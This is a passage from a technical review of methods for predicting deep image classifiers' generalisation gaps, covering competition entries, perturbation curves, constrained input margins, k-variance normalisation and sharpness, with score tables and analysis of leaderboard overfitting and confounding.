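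The second number is an error rate on mixup images. Natekar and Sharma average two training images from the same class, half of each, and count how often the network gives the result a different label. Mixup usually averages random pairs, but a network not trained on such blends is likely to fail on them however well it generalises. The same-class check also detects memorised errors. If one of two "cat" images is really a mislabelled dog, a network that has memorised the wrong label will probably not call their average a cat.

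Both numbers should be larger for networks with larger gaps, and they can be multiplied together because neither has a scale. As little as 1% of the training images gave reasonable estimates.

The index's score depends heavily on the layer used, as with hidden margins. The index alone scored 1.8 on task 1 and 8.0 on task 2 at the first layer, and 25.2 and 22.2 at the third layer from the end. But the best layer on the public networks might not be the best on unseen ones, so the general version uses the first layer, which every network has.

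### The runner-up: augmented training images

Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, reasoned that a network that generalises should give the same answer when an image is altered but its subject is still recognisable. They flip each training image, change its saturation or brightness, crop it, erase a random patch, or replace it with a map of its edges. If the network still predicts the same class, they add the drop in its confidence to the network's score. If the prediction changes, they add a fixed penalty that depends on the alteration.

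Suppose a network is 95% confident that an image shows a cat. If cropping lowers the confidence to 80%, the score rises by 0.15. If a flip combined with a saturation change turns the prediction into "dog", the score rises by 12, the largest penalty in the final entry. A changed prediction adds 6 after a flip alone and only 1 after a brightness change.

In principle, alterations that leave the texture intact should have higher penalties, because a good network should handle them. The final values do not quite follow that rule, since the penalty is 3 for failing on the edge map, which removes most of the texture, but 2 for failing on a cropped image. An earlier submission had these two penalties swapped. Aithal and colleagues set the penalties by trial, and the submission with the new values scored better on the leaderboard.

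### Third place: nearest neighbours in a hidden layer

Lassance, Béthune and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs*, turned a batch of images into a graph. Each node is an image, and an edge links each image to the one with the most similar activations in the penultimate layer. The score, label variation, adds up the disagreement between the labels at the two ends of every edge:

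$$\sigma=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\sum_{c}(Y_{ic}-Y_{jc})^2.$$

$A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between images $i$ and $j$, or 0 if there is none, and $Y_{ic}$ is the share of class $c$ in the label of image $i$. The shares can be fractions because mixup blends both the images and their labels. If an image is 70% cat and 30% dog and its neighbour is 60% cat and 40% dog, the edge contributes 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the neighbour is 100% truck, the edge contributes 0.49 + 0.09 + 1 = 1.58. A low total means the network places images with similar labels close together.

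Lassance and colleagues' first measures used unblended training images. The best, the largest label variation in the last three layers, scored 32.6 on the public tasks and 0.4 on the development tasks. They warn that a badly overfitted network can also arrange its own training images neatly. The version with mixup, taking the median over 80 graphs, scored 11.2 on the public tasks and 13.0 on the development tasks. They cut the 80 graphs to one for the final phase because the hidden datasets have more classes and they feared running out of time, but three of the four hidden tasks used 7% or less of the time allowed.

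### Scores on the hidden tasks

| Task | Winner: index × mixup error | Runner-up: augmentations | Third: label variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 52.6 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 32.1 | 20.6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 57.8 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 24.9 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 44.0 | – | 13.9 |
| 7 | 12.6 | – | 7.6 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 16.2 |
| 9 | 25.9 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| Mean of tasks 6 to 9 | 22.9 | 10.2 | 10.0 |

The third entry's scores on tasks 4 and 5 are for the version with 80 graphs. The runner-up's scores on single tasks come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested their generated images on the competition's networks as well as on DEMOGEN. They left out tasks 6 and 7. (For tasks 1 and 2 their table credits the winner with 25.2 and 22.2, which are really the scores of the Davies-Bouldin index alone at its best layer.)

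The winner scored more than twice as much as the next of the 24 entries. The difference between second and third place means little because the CMI score is noisy. Task 9 has only 32 networks and five settings with two values each, so each group contains just eight networks when the score treats two settings as known, and the score takes the worst result over many such groupings. The winner's measure was also uneven, scoring 44.0 on flowers and 0.0 on task 1, where it gave no information about the gap for some combination of known settings.

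According to Mouton, the winning team's score fell by 41% between the development and hidden tasks, and the runner-up's by 76%. The 76% matches the fall in the runner-up's leaderboard score from 41.8 to 10.2, but the 41% seems to compare two different measures. The winning team, Natekar and Sharma, entered three measures. A margin measure did best on the development tasks (4 and 5), averaging 38.9, while a product measure won the competition with 22.9 on the hidden tasks. A fall from 38.9 to 22.9 is 41%. The product measure had scored 23.9 on the development tasks, so it fell by only 4%, while the margin measure fell by 64% to 13.9.

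The leaderboard therefore predicted poorly even how one team's own entries would rank. If Natekar and Sharma had submitted only their best leaderboard entry, they would still have won, but with a much smaller lead. Each team had three attempts on the hidden tasks, which also helped the runners-up a little. Their attempts used different penalties and scored between 9.2 and about 10.

### Why scores fell

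The organisers reviewed the results in *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021). According to Mouton's summary, they found that measures based on augmented images were especially prone to overfitting the development tasks. An alteration that is a fair test for one dataset can be meaningless for another, and some of the networks had already been trained on altered images.

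The list of tasks supports this. The descriptions of the public and development tasks mention no augmentation, but the organisers altered half of the training examples at random in tasks 6 and 7, and used random flips and crops in task 9. A network trained on flipped images will pass a flip test whether or not it generalises, and the runner-up gave flips its heaviest penalties. Task 8 has a different problem, because its images are greyscale. Changing their saturation has no effect, so the combined flip and saturation test is the same as a flip test.

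Natekar and Sharma anticipated this difficulty. They argued that a useful perturbation must not depend on the dataset or push images into regions the network has never seen, and that averaging two images of one class meets both conditions. The competition partly supports them. The scores of the two mixup-based entries changed little from the development to the hidden tasks, although the third-placed entry was weak on both. But the margin measure whose score fell by 64% also used mixup images, so mixup alone does not protect a measure from overfitting.

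### Curves instead of single points

The organisers released all eight tasks after the competition, and researchers still use them. For example, *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) used them to test measures based on distance from the decision boundary. Later scores are less trustworthy than the originals because anyone can now tune a measure on the formerly hidden networks. Mouton points out that the later papers do not report separate results for the development and hidden tasks, or mention holding out the hidden ones.

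Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, extended the winner's mixup test. Natekar and Sharma blend images half and half. Schiff and colleagues start with a small share of the second image and raise it step by step to one half, recording the network's accuracy at each step. They then borrow the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, to summarise the curve. Let $A(s)$ be the accuracy at perturbation $s$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Gi-score compares the running total of $A$ with that of an ideal network whose accuracy stays at 1:

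$$\mathrm{Gi}=1-2\int_0^1\!\int_0^t A(s)\,ds\,dt=1-2\int_0^1(1-s)\,A(s)\,ds.$$

The ideal network has a Gi-score of 0. Two networks could both have 100% accuracy on unblended images and 60% on half-and-half blends. If the first network's accuracy falls in a straight line between these two points, its Gi-score is 0.13. If the second's has already fallen to 60% halfway between them, its Gi-score is 0.23. The winner's test would give both networks the same score. Schiff and colleagues found real pairs like this, in which the network whose accuracy fell faster had the larger generalisation gap.

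Swapping the order of integration gives the second form of the integral, which has a weight of $1-s$, so accuracy counts most under small perturbations and not at all on half-and-half blends. This may be why the Gi-score and the mixup error complement each other. The best combination in the study merges the two by principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted sum that varies most across the networks. The table gives CMI scores for both measures and their combination, with Zhang and colleagues' method in the last column.

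| Task | Mixup error alone | Gi-score alone | Gi-score and mixup | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 62.6 |
| 2 | 22.8 | 41.8 | 38.1 | 34.7 |
| 4 | 30.3 | 23.0 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 11.5 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| 6 | 35.3 | 42.4 | 40.1 | – |
| 7 | 10.0 | 16.2 | 13.2 | – |
| 8 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 10.3 | 30.3 |
| 9 | 14.2 | 30.5 | 33.2 | 33.5 |
| Mean of tasks 6 to 9 | 16.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 | – |

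The mixup error alone averages 16.8 on the hidden tasks, so the Davies-Bouldin index added about six points to the winning entry. The full curve adds about seven and doesn't require looking inside the network. The combination scores 24.2, slightly above the winner's 22.9, but Schiff and colleagues tried many versions with all the answers available, and choosing among them could easily produce a lead of 1.3. The combination also could not have entered the competition in this form, because it needs a whole set of networks to compute its weights, and the rules required each network to be scored by itself.

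No single mixup measure worked well on every task, so a user with a new architecture would have to guess which to use. For the Network-in-Network tasks, blending images at the input worked best, but pairs from the same class did better on SVHN and Oxford Flowers, and pairs from different classes did better on CIFAR-10 and Oxford Pets. For the VGG-like networks, blending activations from different classes after the first layer worked better. One average of two scores reached 24.8 on task 1, where most mixup measures fail, but only 1.6 on task 4.

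Schiff and colleagues also trained their own VGG and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and tested them on rotated, shifted or recoloured images. They computed the Gi-score by altering the training images in the same way, and it had a higher CMI score than two simpler summaries of accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons. They knew exactly how the test images would differ from the training images, which removes the main difficulty of the competition.

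### Images from a generative network

Zhang and colleagues used a generator trained on each task's training set to produce new images, rather than altering the training images. Their measure, training accuracy minus accuracy on the generated images, estimates the gap itself. Over the six tasks where it worked, its CMI score averages 44.6, against 19.1 for the winner and 30.2 for the runner-up on the same tasks. The measure gave the best result in the two tables on tasks 1, 5, 8 and 9, though its lead over Schiff and colleagues' combination on task 9 is negligible.

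Tuning is less of a concern for this result, because Zhang and colleagues used the generator's default settings and did not search for better ones. But those defaults suit CIFAR-10 and similar datasets. The method failed on Oxford Flowers and Oxford Pets, where small training sets and uneven classes kept the generator from training properly without much adjustment. Labelled images are also scarcest for those tasks, so a substitute for a test set would be most useful there.

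Outside the competition, one image generator per dataset also worked across several architectures. Zhang and colleagues took classifiers from families including VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet and used their accuracy on the generated images as the estimate of test accuracy, with no fitted regression. On CIFAR-10, R² was 0.80 and Kendall's τ was 0.85. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, R² was 0.92 and τ was 0.80.

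It is surprising that this works, since generators of this kind often produce only a narrow range of images. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues used the hidden features of the CIFAR-10 residual networks from DEMOGEN to measure the distance between sets of images, class by class, based on the features' mean and spread. The generated images were closer to the test images than the training images were, although the generator had been trained only on training images. A classifier that has fitted its training set responds differently to those images than to any others, and the generated images don't seem to produce this response.

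Mouton objects that the method doesn't connect generalisation to any property of the network, so it hardly counts as a generalisation measure. This is a drawback if the aim is to understand why some networks generalise, which was the organisers' main purpose, but not if the aim is only to choose among trained networks and a good generator exists for the data.

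## Why do margins fail on some networks, and can they be repaired?

The competition's networks are also a good independent test of margins, because they cover six image datasets and DEMOGEN covers only two. Mouton repeated Jiang and colleagues' regression on these networks, using normalised margins at the input and at the first, middle and last convolutional layers. For each task, Mouton fitted the regression on two-thirds of the networks, scored it on the remaining third, and averaged R² over 15 such splits.

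Some tasks have too few networks to fit a model on five statistics per layer. In task 9, Mouton fitted 20 coefficients and a constant to 21 networks, and the average R² on the held-out networks was about −2,200. Keeping only the third quartile and upper fence of each layer raised the average R² to 0.80. The R² columns below use only these two statistics, for the input alone and for the hidden layers alone. Mouton chose them after seeing results for all the tasks, so the R² scores are slightly optimistic. The other columns give Kendall's τ between test accuracy and the plain average margin, which needs no fitting.

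| Task | R², input | R², hidden | τ, input | τ, first layer | τ, last layer | τ, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (CIFAR-10) | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 2 (SVHN) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 4 (CINIC-10) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 5 (CINIC-10) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 6 (Flowers) | −0.13 | 0.72 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
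| 7 (Pets) | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 8 (Fashion-MNIST) | −0.07 | 0.30 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 9 (CIFAR-10, augmented) | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

On tasks 1, 2 and 4, hidden margins explain more than 90% of the variance, about as much as on DEMOGEN. They do badly on tasks 7 and 8, where the networks' test accuracies lie within 7 points of each other on task 7 and within 3 on task 8. Input margins are worse than guessing the average on three tasks.

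Without a regression to learn how to weight the layers, the choice of layer matters a great deal. The first layer gives the best average τ, but the last layer is much better on task 1 and almost useless on tasks 4 and 5. Averaging over all layers doesn't solve the problem. As on DEMOGEN, nobody can tell in advance which layer to use.

A good τ can also be misleading. On task 2, τ is 0.68 for the input margin and 0.70 for the first hidden layer's margin, but their CMI scores are 6.1 and 37.1. The input margin therefore adds little information about the networks' ordering once some pair of hyperparameters is known.

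Mouton calculated the granulated Kendall's coefficient for each hyperparameter to see which ones cause the failures, and found that they differ from task to task. First-layer margins rank networks that differ only in weight decay almost perfectly on tasks 2, 6 and 9 (0.93 to 1.00) but hardly at all on tasks 1, 4, 7 and 8 (0.00 to 0.29). For dropout, the coefficient is 0.96 on task 2 and −0.53 on task 6, and for depth it is 0.96 on task 1 and −0.50 on task 8. Input margins rank networks that differ only in batch size in nearly reverse order on task 9 (−0.88). Mouton concludes that success depends more on the combination of architecture and dataset than on any one hyperparameter.

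### Does a more exact distance help?

To test whether the first-order formula behind these margins causes the failures, Mouton adapted DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an image that will fool a network. The adapted version uses the formula to find the nearest boundary, moves the image a quarter of the way towards it, recalculates the gradients and repeats. If the image crosses the boundary, the next step takes it back. The search stops when the distance hardly changes. On ten networks from task 1, it found closer boundary points than a general-purpose optimiser.

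Compared with the results of this search, the formula was accurate for images close to the boundary and less reliable for those further away. It overestimated the average input margin of all ten networks from task 1 but was nearly right for ten from task 4.

Measuring the distances more accurately barely changed the rankings. For first-layer margins, the average τ rose from 0.509 to 0.525, and the average CMI score fell slightly, from 16.8 to 16.1. For input margins, τ fell from 0.239 to 0.188. With full steps instead of quarter steps, τ was 0.530 for first-layer margins and 0.256 for input margins. Errors in measuring the distance are therefore not the main reason that margins fail.

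### Mislabelled and noisy images

An average margin also depends on what is in the training set. Mouton trained fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying only their width, and the wider networks generalised better. Mouton trained some networks on clean data. For others, Mouton either gave 20% of the MNIST images or 10% of the CIFAR-10 images a wrong label, or replaced them with random noise of the same average brightness and spread. Nearly all the networks still fitted their training data.

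Within each group, the average input margin grew with width, so input margins can follow generalisation when only one setting varies. Mislabelled images had smaller margins than clean ones and also reduced the margins of the clean images. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" may lie very close to correctly labelled cats, and the network has to fit a boundary between them. The distance to the nearest image with a different label is thus an upper limit on the margin. This limit explains only part of the effect. It accounted for 17% of the variance in margins on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR-10, and actual margins were about a tenth of the limit.

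On MNIST, the noise images were far from any other image, but they also had small margins. Mouton suspects that nothing in training pushes the boundary further from them once the network has memorised them. The noise images did much less harm than wrong labels to accuracy and to the margins of clean images, especially in wide networks. Both kinds of image therefore lower the average margin, but only the mislabelled ones reliably go with a large loss of accuracy. This is unlikely to explain the failures in the competition, because the networks in each task share a training set, but it makes average margins risky for comparing networks trained on different data.

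Normalisation caused a further problem on MNIST, where the normalised hidden margin shrank as the networks became wider and more accurate. Most of that decline disappeared when Mouton left the normalisation out.

### Directions in which real images never vary

Mouton adopts an explanation from David Stutz and co-workers for why input margins can fail. Every MNIST digit has a black border, so the training set contains no examples with grey border pixels, and a small change there may be enough to change the predicted label. The nearest boundary then lies in a direction in which test images never vary, so the distance to it is a poor predictor of test accuracy.

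Photographs have no black border, but they also vary much more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis finds these directions. The first principal component is the direction in which the training images vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so there are 3,072 components.

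Mouton took 12 networks from four tasks, moved 10,000 images to their nearest boundary points and split each movement into components. The leading components, accounting for 70% of the variation between images, received about 1% of the movement or less. The weakest, accounting for the last 1% of the variation, received between 40% and 80%. These shares are sums of absolute sizes, so they partly reflect the number of weak components. But the movement per component was largest in the middle group, not among the leading components, as the explanation requires.

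The same reasoning explains why adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to fool it, can lower accuracy on ordinary test images. Mouton cites studies in which this happened, although the training should enlarge the input margins. It can push the boundary back in directions in which ordinary images never vary, which does not improve test accuracy and may use up capacity. In an earlier study that Mouton describes, penalising small margins increased the average margin but did not significantly improve accuracy on cleanly labelled data.

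### Margins on mixup and augmented images

One repair keeps the hidden margins but measures them on images the network has not seen. Natekar and Sharma argue that even if two networks have equal margins on their training images and classify every altered image correctly, the altered images may lie much closer to the boundary in one network than in the other. They therefore measured normalised margins on altered images and replaced the regression with a single average. One version used mixup, and the other changed the contrast of the training images, flipped them and zoomed in.

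Altering the images gave a modest benefit on the two public tasks. Plain margins had CMI scores of 1.9 on task 1 and 40.0 on task 2, compared with 1.1 and 47.3 for mixup, and 5.7 and 44.6 for augmentation. The details of the calculation may matter more than the choice of images, since Mouton's average over all layers, on unaltered images, scored 29.6 on task 1.

### Dividing by how tightly each class clusters

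Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, changed the normalisation instead. Total variation measures how widely all the activations spread, but it ignores how they are grouped. Their replacement, the k-variance, comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one set of points onto another at the lowest cost. Draw two random samples of $k$ images from one class, with activations $\mathbf a_1,\dots,\mathbf a_k$ and $\mathbf b_1,\dots,\mathbf b_k$. Pair them off so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, and take the expected value over many draws:

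$$V_k=\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\pi}\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert\mathbf a_i-\mathbf b_{\pi(i)}\rVert\Big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways of pairing. Suppose a neuron's activation is near 0 for cats seen from the front and near 10 for cats in profile. If one sample gives 0 and 10 and the other gives 1 and 11, the best pairing costs 1, although the four activations have a standard deviation of 5. Large samples rarely divide very unevenly between the two groups, so the k-variance stays low for a class made of tight clusters.

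The k-variance leads to a bound on the test error. Cut the network at some layer, treat the part before the cut as fixed, and let $L_c$ be the fastest rate at which the output margin of class $c$ can change as the activations at the cut move. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr[\text{wrong label}]\;\le\;\hat{\mathcal R}_\gamma+\mathbb E_c\Big[\frac{L_c}{\gamma}\,V_{n_c}(c)\Big]+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

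where $\hat{\mathcal R}_\gamma$ is the share of the $n$ training images with an output margin of $\gamma$ or less, $n_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$, and $V_{n_c}(c)$ is that class's k-variance with $k=n_c$. The proof compares the training images with a fresh sample of the same size. Moving an image's activations onto those of its partner changes its margin by at most $L_c$ times the distance moved, so the average margins of the two samples differ by at most $L_c$ times the average cost of the pairing. The bound is small if the classes are tightly clustered and far apart. A weakness is that it treats the layers before the cut as fixed, whereas training fits them to the same images.

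Chuang and colleagues divide each margin by estimates of $L_c$ and $V_k$, averaged over the classes. This made output margins better predictors. Averaged over the eight tasks, the CMI score was 5.3 for raw output margins, 2.4 after Bartlett and colleagues' spectral normalisation and 14.0 after division by the first layer's k-variance. For first-layer hidden margins, k-variance did about as well as total variation, averaging 17.4 against 17.3. It was ahead on only two of the eight tasks, and its main advantage for hidden margins is that a theorem supports it.

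### Searching only where images vary

Mouton and two colleagues set out the most successful repair in *Input margins can predict generalization too*. If the nearest boundary lies in an irrelevant direction, one can forbid the search from going there. Their constrained margin is the distance to the boundary when an image may move only along the first few principal components of the training data. With $m$ components as the rows of a matrix $P$, the first-order formula for an image $\mathbf x$ of class $i$ and another class $j$ becomes

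$$d(\mathbf x)=\frac{f_i(\mathbf x)-f_j(\mathbf x)}{\big\lVert P\,\big(\nabla f_i(\mathbf x)-\nabla f_j(\mathbf x)\big)\big\rVert_2}.$$

The only change from the ordinary margin is the $P$, which removes the part of the gradient that lies outside the permitted directions.

Suppose each image in a dataset has two pixels. The first is on the object and varies from picture to picture, and the second is on the border and is always black, so the first principal component is (1, 0). Networks A and B both have a score difference of 2 on some image. A's gradient difference is (0.5, 2), so it reacts strongly to the border pixel, while B's is (1, 0).

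| | Ordinary margin | Constrained margin, $m=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2/√(0.5² + 2²) = 0.97 | 2/0.5 = 4 |
| Network B | 2/1 = 2 | 2/1 = 2 |

The ordinary margin is larger for B. But the border pixel never changes in a real image, and the object pixel has to change twice as much to fool A as to fool B.

A standard rule sets the number of components at the bend in the curve of explained variation. This gave three for SVHN and Oxford Pets, four for Fashion-MNIST, five for CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, and eight for Oxford Flowers. The measure is an average over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images and takes one or two minutes to compute per network.

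The iterative search was worthwhile only for constrained margins, where it raised the average τ from 0.58 to 0.66 and the average CMI score from 17.6 to 28.1. A likely reason is that the boundary is further away in the permitted directions, and the formula is less accurate at larger distances. The search also keeps every pixel within its valid range, which raised τ on Fashion-MNIST from 0.47 to 0.60.

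Further tests support the explanation based on direction. When Mouton used ten components at a time on tasks 1 and 6, the leading ones gave the best rankings and much later ones gave τ near or below zero. Ten components chosen at random also did much worse than the leading ones. As Mouton allowed more components, the results approached those of ordinary input margins. Ordinary boundary points are also indistinguishable from the original photograph, whereas constrained ones may have blacked-out regions, altered colours or, on Fashion-MNIST, a faint pair of sleeves.

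### The repairs compared

The table gives CMI scores. The plain and k-variance columns use hidden margins at the first layer.

| Task | Plain | Mixup images | Augmented images | k-variance | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 18.0 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 37.7 | 47.3 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 43.2 | 47.2 | 30.6 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 34.6 | 22.8 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 30.7 |
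| 7 | 5.0 | 22.0 | 12.0 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 13.4 |
| 9 | 23.7 | 20.8 | 15.3 | 21.2 | 51.5 |
| Mean of tasks 6 to 9 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 27.2 |

Constrained margins score far higher than the other margin measures on the hidden tasks. Mouton compared them with the competition's winning entry and with Schiff and colleagues' combination of Gi-score and mixup, and constrained margins led on four of the eight tasks (1, 2, 8 and 9). That comparison left out the second- and third-placed entries and Zhang and colleagues' generated images. With these included, constrained margins lead only on tasks 2 and 9.

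Constrained margins average 27.2 on the hidden tasks, compared with 22.9 for the winner and 24.2 for Schiff and colleagues. Mouton chose the settings using only tasks 1 to 5, so the result is closer to a real competition entry than most later scores. However, the lead comes entirely from task 9, which has only 32 networks. Over tasks 6 to 8, constrained margins average 19.1, below the winner's 21.9 and Schiff and colleagues' 21.2.

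### Where constrained margins still fail

The worst result is on task 5, with a CMI score of 4.8 and a τ of 0.22. Task 4 has the same design and dataset, but its τ is 0.66. The known difference is that the task 4 networks use batch normalisation and the task 5 networks do not. The first-order version's best τ on task 5 was only 0.40, with 270 components. Mouton could not explain this or check the other tasks, because the competition's files don't record which networks used batch normalisation, and the organiser Mouton asked did not remember.

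The relation between margin and accuracy also changes with depth. On task 1, networks with two convolutional layers and networks with six have different accuracies at the same margin. The effect is weaker on task 6 but still visible. Differences in other hyperparameters cause problems only on some tasks, as they do for hidden margins. For example, among networks that differ only in weight decay, the granulated coefficient is 1.00 on task 9 and −0.13 on task 4.

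The method also assumes that the directions in which images vary most are the ones that distinguish the classes. Mouton constructs a counterexample with two features. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is random noise. A network that uses only the first feature classifies every point correctly, with an ordinary margin of 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first principal component points along the first feature, and the constrained margin is also about 1. If the standard deviation is 10, it points along the noise instead. The search then runs almost parallel to the boundary, so the constrained margin is enormous even though the classes are no further apart. The method's good scores suggest that this is uncommon in small photographs, but it could happen with other kinds of data.

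All the networks in these tests are small. Mouton's convolutional networks have between 2 and 12 layers, and the dissertation leaves out larger ones such as ResNets because of the computation required. The tests don't include transformers either. Evidence on ordinary input margins in larger networks is contradictory. Mouton cites one comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, including ResNets, in which the more accurate networks were easier to fool with small changes to an image, and another of eight in which they were harder to fool.

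## Do the predictors detect generalisation or only the training settings?

The settings that researchers choose before training largely determine a network's generalisation gap. For each of seven hyperparameters, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ranked networks by the gap that practitioners would expect, such as a smaller gap with more dropout, and compared this with the true ranking among networks that differed only in that hyperparameter. Kendall's τ was 0.97 for dropout, 0.91 for depth, 0.74 for weight decay, 0.73 for learning rate, 0.65 for batch size, 0.17 for width and −0.06 for the choice of optimiser.

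A measure that rises or falls steadily with the dropout rate will therefore rank networks almost perfectly along that axis, in the correct or reverse order, even if it has nothing to do with generalisation. This is confounding, where a third variable moves two quantities that don't affect each other. Tan and colleagues tested for it by removing the effect of the learning rate. It is also a real possibility in the other collections above, because the settings alone predicted accuracy well in the Small CNN Zoo, and Ballester and colleagues' persistence diagrams sorted the competition's networks by depth.

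### What sharpness is

Sharpness, the rise in training loss when the weights change, performed best of all the measures in the 2019 study, but it is also the most disputed. Training ends near a low point of that loss. The loss surface is slightly different for new data, so the low point shifts. The trained weights still have a low loss after the shift if the low point is in a wide valley, but they may not if the valley is narrow.

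Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, distinguish an average-case version, which adds random noise $\boldsymbol\delta$ of typical size $\rho$ to each weight, from a worst-case version, which searches for the most damaging change up to size $\rho$:

$$S_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb E_{\boldsymbol\delta}\big[L(\mathbf w+\boldsymbol\delta)\big]-L(\mathbf w),\qquad S_{\max}=\max_{\lVert\boldsymbol\delta\rVert\le\rho}L(\mathbf w+\boldsymbol\delta)-L(\mathbf w).$$

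Rescaling a network's weights can make its loss much more sensitive to a change in one weight, even if the network still computes the same function. For example, a ReLU network with one hidden neuron, a positive incoming weight $u$ and an outgoing weight $v$ outputs $uv$ for an input of 1. If the correct output is 1, the loss is $(uv-1)^2$, which is zero both for $u=v=1$ and for $u=10$, $v=0.1$. Adding 0.1 to $v$ raises the loss to 0.01 in the first case and to 1 in the second.

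| Weights | Loss | Loss after adding 0.1 to each weight | Loss after raising each weight by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u=1$, $v=1$ | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| $u=10$, $v=0.1$ | 0 | 1.04 | 0.04 |

Adaptive sharpness changes each weight in proportion to its size, as in the last column, so it has the same value for both networks. It still depends on the scale of the class scores, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also compute a version that first divides the scores by their standard deviation.

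### Forty measures on 10,000 networks

Jiang and colleagues trained their 2,187 configurations five times on CIFAR-10 and once on SVHN, and computed about 40 measures. They left out data augmentation to avoid one confounder. Networks trained with it usually generalise better but often cannot fit their training data completely, so any measure related to training error would predict generalisation well just by detecting the augmentation.

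The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The middle three columns are the granulated scores for single hyperparameters. For the sharpness measures, the researchers looked for the largest change in the weights that keeps the training error at or below 10%. A network is sharp if only small changes stay within that limit.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | Depth | Dropout | Learning rate | CMI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
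| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 | −0.67 | 0.036 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 | −0.72 | 0.013 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.52 | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| Inverse output margin | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.59 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
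| Weight norm and average-case sharpness | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.023 |
| Weight norm and worst-case sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | −0.36 | 0.72 | 0.022 |
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.054 |
| Steps to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.26 | −0.28 | 0.44 | −0.86 | −0.26 | 0.013 |
| Variance of gradients at the end | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.033 |
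| True gap plus noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.164 |

The spectral-norm bound, which resembles Bartlett and colleagues', ranks networks in the wrong order for all seven hyperparameters. Deeper networks, for example, had larger values and smaller gaps. Dropout also raised most of the norms while shrinking the gap. The bound still has the highest CMI score of the norms because CMI ignores direction, and most of the bound's information is about depth. The path norm does better, but its τ of 0.37 is about what a measure that tracked only depth would get (0.36). Its Ψ of 0.31 is well above the 0.11 of such a measure, so it does contain information beyond depth.

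Sharpness relative to weight size was the best measure. It ranked networks in the right direction for every hyperparameter, and its Ψ was slightly higher than that of the true gap with 2 points of noise. Some measures of the training process also worked. Networks that took longer to reach a loss of 0.1 had smaller gaps, although the time from 0.1 to 0.01 made no difference. The variance of the gradients between batches at the end of training had a positive score for all seven hyperparameters.

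These results don't rule out confounding by the training settings. For the learning rate, relative sharpness scored 0.76, but the learning rate itself scored 0.73. One could also rank the networks by giving each a point for every step towards more dropout, more depth, smaller batches and so on. Among networks that differ in one setting, this ranking would match the expected order, so its Ψ would be the average of the seven τ values for the expected orders, 0.59. That is higher than any measure in the table, although the ranking uses neither the weights nor the images. The CMI score shows that sharpness has information beyond any two of the settings, but doesn't show that it has information beyond all seven.

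### The worst case instead of the average

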